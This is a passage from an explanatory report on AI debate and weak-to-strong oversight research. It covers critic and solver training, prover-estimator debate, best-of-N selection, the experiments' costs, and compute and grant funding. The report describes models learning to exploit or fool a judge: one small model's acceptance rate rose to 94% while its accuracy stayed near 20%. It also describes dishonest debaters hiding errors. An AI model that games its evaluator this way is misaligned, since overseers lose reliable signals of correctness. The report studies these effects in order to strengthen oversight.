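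The critic most likely exploits the judge because it is rewarded for rejections whether or not they are deserved. Hard problems, a capable judge and short critiques reduce what the critic gains from exploitation, but none removes the incentive. The DeepMind team similarly expects critics to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. Carro and colleagues call debate promising for training but regard judge exploitation as an open problem.

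Word limits also have a drawback, since a critic cannot explain a subtle error in 100 words. A critic that DeepMind trained using the correct answers learned to recognise wrong solutions reasonably well but was slow to learn to convince the judge of the truth. A better critic may therefore help little if the judge cannot follow its arguments or does not change its verdict.

Rerunning the Qwen experiment with a 100-word limit would cost a few hundred dollars and distinguish between some of these explanations. The accuracy gain needs repeating anyway, because the published curves come from a single random seed and more effort went into the debate prompts than into the baseline's.

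The Qwen runs were also a poor test of DeepMind's main claim, that debate prevents accuracy from collapsing, because accuracy rose throughout the Qwen baseline. Perhaps 100 steps were too few for a collapse to appear.

Small models can learn to exploit a judge. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics problems, using the model's own verdicts on its answers as the reward, with no critic. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead, the acceptance rate hardly moved and accuracy rose slightly, so the judge's rewards caused the rise in acceptance.

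Adding judges from other model families did not reliably protect against this. After training, judges from three families unanimously accepted 255 answers that they had not unanimously accepted before, including 117 that none of the judges had accepted at first. The experiment reproduced the widening gap between verdicts and truth at low cost, but not the fall in accuracy that DeepMind saw.

### Prover-estimator debate on small models

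The theorists' newer protocols are harder to train. In *When Debate Fails*, a 2026 Harvard paper for an AAAI symposium, Guan and Hou tried prover-estimator debate, a protocol that Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced in 2025.

The prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the estimator gives each one a probability of being true. The prover then picks the claim it thinks the estimator is most wrong about and breaks it down further. An oracle checks the last claim. A dishonest prover should have trouble hiding an error, because the estimator can lower its probability for a suspicious set of claims without finding the flaw.

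Guan and Hou used QuALITY questions, with commercial models as the oracle. They mostly used a 1-billion-parameter Llama model in both roles. They trained the estimator to minimise the Brier score, (y − p)², where p is its estimated probability that the claim is true, and y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. An estimator that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

Neither the estimator nor the prover clearly learned anything. The estimator's scores fluctuated throughout, and its accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its outputs barely changed from the original model's. Runs with 3-billion and 8-billion-parameter models did no better. The 8-billion-parameter run took four days to complete 120 iterations and used 200 GB of GPU memory.

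Guan and Hou call the failure "structural rather than artifacts of scale". They argue that a protocol may reward honesty at an equilibrium that gradient-based training has no way to reach. The concern is reasonable, but their experiment is weak evidence for it. They updated the prover only once every five iterations, or about 20 times in 100 iterations. In a sample debate from the 3-billion model, the smaller claims had little to do with the original one, and the estimator's output was close to 0.5 each time, even though its input included the story.

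If the prover cannot break down a claim sensibly, the experiment does not test what happens when a capable prover tries to deceive. Guan and Hou list model size, compute and shallow debates among their limitations, and they recommend training the estimator on its own first. Their result mainly shows that this protocol needs more capable models than they had the resources to train.

### Best-of-N in place of training

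In a 2026 study, the research organisation Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N sampling instead of training. Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues had earlier used the method to get more persuasive debaters. Arcadia Alignment applied it to the solver as well as the critic and measured whether the selected solutions were correct.

For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. An open-weight judge, Qwen3.6-35B, answered yes or no in a single token, and the researchers used its probability of yes as the score.

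They could then imitate different amounts of training without generating any more text. If N solutions are ranked by score and k is a solution's rank from the bottom, best-of-n selects it with probability

(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ.

The first term is the chance that none of n random draws ranks higher than this solution, and the second is the chance that all of them rank lower. With 50 solutions, the top one has a 2% chance of selection when n is 1 and an 18% chance when n is 10. The critic's selection uses the same method but favours the critiques that lower the judge's score most. The researchers apply the critic's selection first, then rank the solutions by how well they hold up against the selected critiques.

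Without a critic, selecting for the judge's approval improved accuracy on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles by about 20 points but reduced it on programming problems. Adding a critic improved accuracy overall and reversed the decline on programming. A rebuttal helped on puzzles and programming but hurt on formal proofs. A comparable amount of extra reasoning by the solver did not account for the gains on puzzles and programming, but it did at least as well as debate on proofs.

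Selecting stronger critiques, however, added almost nothing to the solver's accuracy. A follow-up analysis found that extra critiques help mainly because averaging the judge's scores over them reduces noise. Picking the harshest critique made a noticeable difference only on programming problems with a rebuttal. If this holds in training, developers could use a fixed critic and avoid most of the added difficulty of debate training.

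The method costs less than training a frontier model but is still expensive. Each question takes 50 + 2,500 + 50,000 = 52,550 calls to the debater, which cost about $500, plus $3 for judging. The main set of 28 questions therefore costs about $14,000, as much as 56 of the Qwen training runs. Almost all of this is spent on rebuttals, and stopping after the critiques would take 2,550 calls, or perhaps $25 per question. For this money, outsiders can experiment on a strong proprietary model that they have no means of training in this way.

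### What best-of-N can miss

DeepMind's preliminary runs conflict with Arcadia Alignment's findings on frozen critics. When DeepMind's researchers trained a solver against a frozen critic, the results were no better than with the judge alone, and they concluded that the critic has to train alongside the solver. Their report is brief and gives no figures for these runs, but it describes real training, while Arcadia Alignment studied a substitute for training in detail.

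One possible reason for the disagreement is that a solver in training can adapt to a fixed critic. Over many steps, it can learn to make more of the mistakes the critic misses. In best-of-N, the solver writes all its solutions without having been trained against the critic, and selection is limited to those solutions.

Best-of-N also does little to bring out rare behaviour, because selecting from N samples can make a behaviour at most N times as common. If a trick appears in one solution in 10,000, best-of-10 raises that to at most one in 1,000, whereas training can keep reinforcing the trick until it appears in nearly every solution.

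Selection also starts afresh on every question, whereas training would make a trick that fools the judge on one problem more likely on the next. In DeepMind's runs with less data, exploiting the judge carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did, which suggests that leaving out this effect is a serious omission.

Differences in averaging may matter too. Arcadia Alignment scored its unselected critic over a pool of 50 critiques per solution, while DeepMind's judge gave eight verdicts on the same critique. One bad critique therefore had less influence in the best-of-N study, which could make a fixed critic look better there.

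Arcadia Alignment regards success with best-of-N as necessary but not sufficient for success in training. "Not sufficient" is well supported, but "necessary" is doubtful because training can also bring out good behaviour that is rare at first. For example, a critic might learn a way of finding errors that none of its first 50 critiques used. A researcher who relied on best-of-N would have dropped critic training before that could happen.

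The study had other limits that would tend to hide the value of a better critic. To save money, the researchers turned off Sonnet 4.6's private reasoning. As a result, critics often raised several false objections before reaching a real one, and by then the judge had reason to distrust them. The estimates also became noisier as selection grew stronger, so small gains were hard to detect with 28 questions.

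A direct comparison would train two solvers on the same problems with the same judge, one against a fixed critic and the other against a critic that trains with it. It would then check whether best-of-N had predicted which would do better. An open-weight model at the Qwen experiment's prices would be enough for a first attempt. Researchers at Arcadia Alignment plan to compare their method with full training runs.

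## Which groups ran the experiments, and how far cost decided it

An outside group can now train debaters for a few hundred dollars, but most researchers have not said what their experiments cost. The largest known costs are $18,000 for Anthropic's automated search on two small models and about $14,000 for the 28 main questions in Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*. The table lists the main experiments, with those led by companies first. A dash in the last column means the researchers stated no cost.

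| Study | Strongest model | Access | Method | Human judges | Stated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues, Anthropic, 2022 | In-house chat model | Own model | Prompting | 10 | – |
| Burns and colleagues, OpenAI, 2023 | GPT-4 base model | Own models | Training | None | – |
| Anthropic's debate project, 2023 | A version of Claude 2 | Own model | Training | None | – |
| Kenton and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2024 | Gemini Pro 1.5 | Own model | Prompting | None | – (5 million calls) |
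| Google DeepMind's debate training, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Own model | Training | None | – |
| Wen and colleagues, Anthropic, 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4, in one trial | Open-weight, then own model | Training | None | $18,000 for the search |
| Parrish and colleagues, NYU, 2022 (two studies) | No AI | – | Human debaters | 194, then 16 | About $21 an hour for writers |
| Michael and colleagues, NYU, 2023 | GPT-4 | API | Prompting | 19 | – |
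| Khan and colleagues, University College London with Anthropic staff and others, 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | API | Prompting, best-of-N | Yes | – |
| Arnesen and colleagues, NYU, 2024 | Llama 3 8B as debater, GPT-4 Turbo as judge | Open-weight, API | Training | None | – (donated compute) |
| EleutherAI, 2024 | Llama 3 8B | Open-weight | Training | None | – |
| Goel and colleagues, mostly universities, 2025 | Students of up to 9 billion parameters | Open-weight | Training | None | – |
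| Engels and colleagues, MIT, 2025 | 14 models, many proprietary | API | Prompting | None | – |
| Rahman and colleagues, universities, 2025 | GPT-4o | API | Prompting | 68 | About $16 an hour, plus $1,973 for screening |
| Carro and colleagues, mostly universities, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | API | Prompting | 507 | £10.40 to £19.63 an hour |
| Elasky and colleagues, Palaestra Research, 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | API | Prompting | None | – |
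| Arcadia Alignment, 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | API | Best-of-N | None | About $500 a question |
| Solver and critic trained from Qwen, 2026 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Hosted training | Training | None | $250 a run |
| Guan and Hou, Harvard, 2026 | Llama, up to 8 billion parameters | Open-weight | Training | None | – |

Company labs ran the experiments on long series of models and every experiment that trained a proprietary model as student or debater. Universities and small organisations ran nearly all the studies with human judges and most of the prompted debates, and did most of the training of open-weight models.

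There are exceptions in both directions. Google DeepMind's 2024 study only prompted its models, and Anthropic's search used models that anyone can download. The NYU team, meanwhile, fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo as a judge through OpenAI's API, so outsiders have trained a proprietary model when its owner sold that service. The table covers only published work, and companies may have run inexpensive studies that they never released.

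### Where price and access come apart

The table alone is not enough to show that cost produced this division. OpenAI had the money to pretrain GPT-4 and the only copy of it, so either could explain why nobody else ran its experiment. Experiments that were either expensive or hard to access, but not both, are more informative.

Studies with human judges need wages but no special access. Companies could most easily pay those wages, but the only company-led study in the table with human participants had ten. The largest panel belonged to Carro and colleagues, 17 researchers mostly based in Argentina, whose statistical plan called for at least 200 people and who analysed 507. Kenton and colleagues used model judges partly to save money, but Google could have paid for a human panel as large as Carro's, so speed and priorities explain that choice better than inability to pay.

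A weak-to-strong experiment on an open model series is a case where both price and access are favourable, and still nobody in the table ran a long one. EleutherAI released such a series, Pythia, in 2023. It has eight main sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data. Running all 28 pairs on 22 datasets takes 616 student runs. If each run covers 4 million tokens and every student is counted at the largest size, the total is at most

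616 × 6 × (12 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

A data-centre GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish in about 123 hours, which would cost about $370 at an assumed $3 an hour. Short training runs use hardware inefficiently, but even at a tenth of that speed the bill would be under $4,000. Compute cost therefore does not explain why EleutherAI used a single pair of newer models for its repeat. The Pythia models are weak by 2024 standards, which may have made them unattractive, and a long series takes more staff time than one pair.

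Pythia could not have replaced OpenAI's series, however. Its largest model took about 170 times as much pretraining compute as its smallest, while the factor for OpenAI's series was roughly ten million. Cost matters here indirectly. OpenAI paid for GPT-4 because it wanted a product, and the smaller models and fine-tuning were comparatively cheap to add. An outside group would have had to pay for all of it just to run the experiment.

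Researchers' remarks suggest that cost more often changed how they ran an experiment than whether they ran one. Goel and colleagues chose low-rank fine-tuning because of their budget. Arcadia Alignment presents best-of-N as a way to reduce the risk of training runs "before committing to RL" (reinforcement learning). Elasky and Nakasako want to test debate under training and have said that this might be expensive. Companies face cost constraints too. Anthropic's researchers began with best-of-N in 2023 because RL was slow and costly.

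OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* (2026) makes the broader claim that work needing frontier models and significant compute is "often difficult for independent researchers to explore". This is credible, but a grant can pay for the compute without giving researchers access to frontier models.

### OpenAI's pledge of a fifth of its compute

The clearest report that a compute shortage stopped this kind of work comes from inside OpenAI. In July 2023, the company set up its Superalignment team, which produced the weak-to-strong study that December. OpenAI promised the team's field of research "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

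Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, reported that the team never received anything close to the promised 20%. His *Fortune* article relies on about half a dozen anonymous sources, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. The team instead got a much smaller amount through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for more between reviews, but the sources said senior managers routinely refused.

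The promise was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. The base was also unclear in practice. A fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, spread evenly over four years, is 5% of that compute a year. If the company's total capacity had then doubled annually, the team's share of the total would have fallen from 5% in the first year to about 0.6% in the fourth, even if OpenAI had kept its promise.

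In April 2026, Tech Brew summarised a *New Yorker* investigation that put the team's actual share of compute at around 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware. On the loosest reading of the promise, that would have been an acceptable start, but OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, ten months after announcing it, which left no later years in which to raise the share.

Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote publicly when he resigned that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". Five of Kahn's sources said the problem got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023, though another said it had existed from the start. One source said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas, but Kahn does not describe those ideas.

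The GPT-4 experiments still went ahead in these conditions, which is understandable because fine-tuning takes far less compute than pretraining. A company's wealth is a poor measure of what its safety researchers can spend, because they compete with product teams for the same chips. A university group with a modest grant may have more freedom to choose its experiment.

### Models, data, people and software

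No outside group could have exactly repeated DeepMind's debate training or OpenAI's GPT-4 study, whatever its budget, because both relied on private models and data. A well-funded outsider could train a large open-weight model on similar problems, but that would answer a slightly different question. For experiments on production models, access explains better than cost which groups ran them.

Limited access to models also stopped the NYU researchers who tried debates about computer programs. None of the commercial models they could pay to use misled judges well enough, so spending more on API calls would not have helped.

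Research interests explain much of the rest. DeepMind's researchers consider it natural for a developer to use its previous model as the judge when training the next one, so their experiment resembles a process DeepMind might adopt. Carro and colleagues drew on studies of how groups of people reason together. In their discussion condition, two to four participants talked for three to ten minutes, and a neutral coordinator encouraged them to speak and ended the conversation. A group with that background would probably choose human judges even with a large computing budget.

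People have moved between these organisations, so the division is less sharp than it looks in the table. Samuel Bowman led both the NYU group and Anthropic's 2022 experiment. Leike now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* Jan Hendrik Kirchner co-wrote OpenAI's weak-to-strong study and later worked on automated researchers at Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who proposed debate while at OpenAI, is chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Jonah Brown-Cohen, who designed the later debate protocols with Irving, co-wrote the DeepMind training study.

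This movement of researchers affects which questions get attention. UK AISI acknowledges that its research agenda has many questions about debate and scalable oversight largely because its teams and collaborators had worked on those topics. Similarly, weak-to-strong research moved from OpenAI to Anthropic with some of the people who started it.

Software difficulty is probably the weakest explanation for who did the work, though it clearly affected how long the work took. Training debaters is harder to program than ordinary fine-tuning. DeepMind's system picks a random turn in each debate, samples several alternative responses from that point and trains on them. The researchers say that balancing the two players took care and repeated attempts. But outside groups have built on each other's code. Goel and colleagues used EleutherAI's, and Elasky and colleagues used NYU's. Carro and colleagues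 and Anthropic have since released the code and data for their 2026 studies.

### Grants, fellowships and hosted training

OpenAI announced $10 million in grants alongside its weak-to-strong study. Burns and colleagues invited graduate students, academics and other researchers to apply for funding to study superhuman AI alignment, especially weak-to-strong generalization. OpenAI disbanded the team behind the programme five months later.

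In 2026, OpenAI instead gave $7.5 million, about £5.6 million, to the Alignment Project, a fund that UK AISI had launched in July 2025. OpenAI says its money pays for more projects and does not influence which ones AISI selects. AISI made the first awards in February 2026. Its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that 466 institutions submitted more than 800 applications and that 60 applications, or about 7.5%, succeeded.

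The grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and recipients could also get cloud computing and API credits. Dividing the full £27 million by 60 gives an average of £450,000, or roughly $600,000. Even the minimum grant, about $67,000, would pay for about 268 runs of the Qwen debate experiment. The cost of compute should therefore not prevent a funded group from training debaters on open models, and most of the money would go to salaries.

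It is less clear how much the fund has supported debate research. None of the three projects AISI describes in its announcement is a debate experiment. The closest is at LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, where one component of an AI system proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Of the other two, one applies economics to AI control and the other is about how predictable training is.

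The fund is also currently closed to new applicants, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, which says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although AISI expects to offer other academic grants. When the UK government announced the awards in February 2026, it had said a second round was due to open, and AISI had expected it to open in the summer.

AISI's Challenge Fund is smaller and focuses instead mainly on misuse and security, though applicants may propose other subjects. According to UK AISI's *Grants*, the fund launched in March 2025 and offers awards of £50,000 to £200,000 to universities and non-profit organisations. AISI decides case by case whether to provide compute, and normally pays monthly in arrears after the recipient reports on agreed milestones. Payment in arrears suits a university better than a small organisation with little cash.

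Philanthropy has funded both university and independent work. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended $15.7 million in an earlier round for alignment research with deep learning. The recipients included Bowman at NYU, in the category of techniques for improving human feedback. It later supported the Palaestra project. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that the funder's grants for technical alignment and oversight totaled about $12 million in 2024, less than the UK fund had at launch.

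Anthropic's Fellows programme offers a route into a company, although its projects all use open-weight models. Researchers elsewhere could therefore have run much of the automated weak-to-strong study for about the same $18,000. The link with Anthropic added the last step, a trial on Sonnet 4 with the company's production training system. That trial showed no significant gain, which nobody would have learned from the open models.

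Hosted training removes the need to own or manage hardware. Thinking Machines, the company that gave the Palaestra project API credits, launched one such service, Tinker, in 2025. The researcher writes the training procedure, and Tinker runs it on the company's machines. It fine-tunes open-weight models with low-rank training, which updates only a small set of added parameters. As the $250 Qwen run shows, a group can train both players in a debate without buying a GPU, provided that the service offers a suitable model and low-rank training is enough. DeepMind updated all of its model's parameters, so low-rank training might not reproduce its result.

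### What outsiders can run in 2026

Outside groups can now run most of the basic designs with open-weight models. They can train a strong student on weak labels, train a solver against a critic, examine internal activations, or remove a model's tendency to avoid deception and then test whether a judge detects the deception. Some of these models are strong enough for demanding tasks. Qwen3.5-122B, for example, solved 73.7% of the programming problems in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. Its parameters take about 244 GB at the usual two bytes each, so it needs at least four 80 GB GPUs just to hold them, which is within reach of a university cluster.

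Training debaters on human verdicts is also technically possible, but cost is a serious obstacle. The Qwen experiment used 100 steps of 512 debates, or 51,200 debates per run. At $16.40 an hour and five minutes per debate, human judges' wages would total about $70,000, or 280 times the price of the run with a model judge. Fifty people working at once would need about 85 hours. A large grant could pay for one such run, but repeating it with several random seeds and a baseline would cost several hundred thousand dollars. None of the companies in the table has published a run of this kind either.

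Other experiments are still unavailable to outsiders at any ordinary price. Outsiders have no model series that spans a ten-million-fold range of compute and ends near the frontier. They can use public preference datasets in place of ChatGPT's private comparisons, but they cannot check whether a method that works on the public data also works on the private data. They also cannot test a new method in the training of a commercial model, so a group that develops one on Qwen has to persuade a developer to run that trial.
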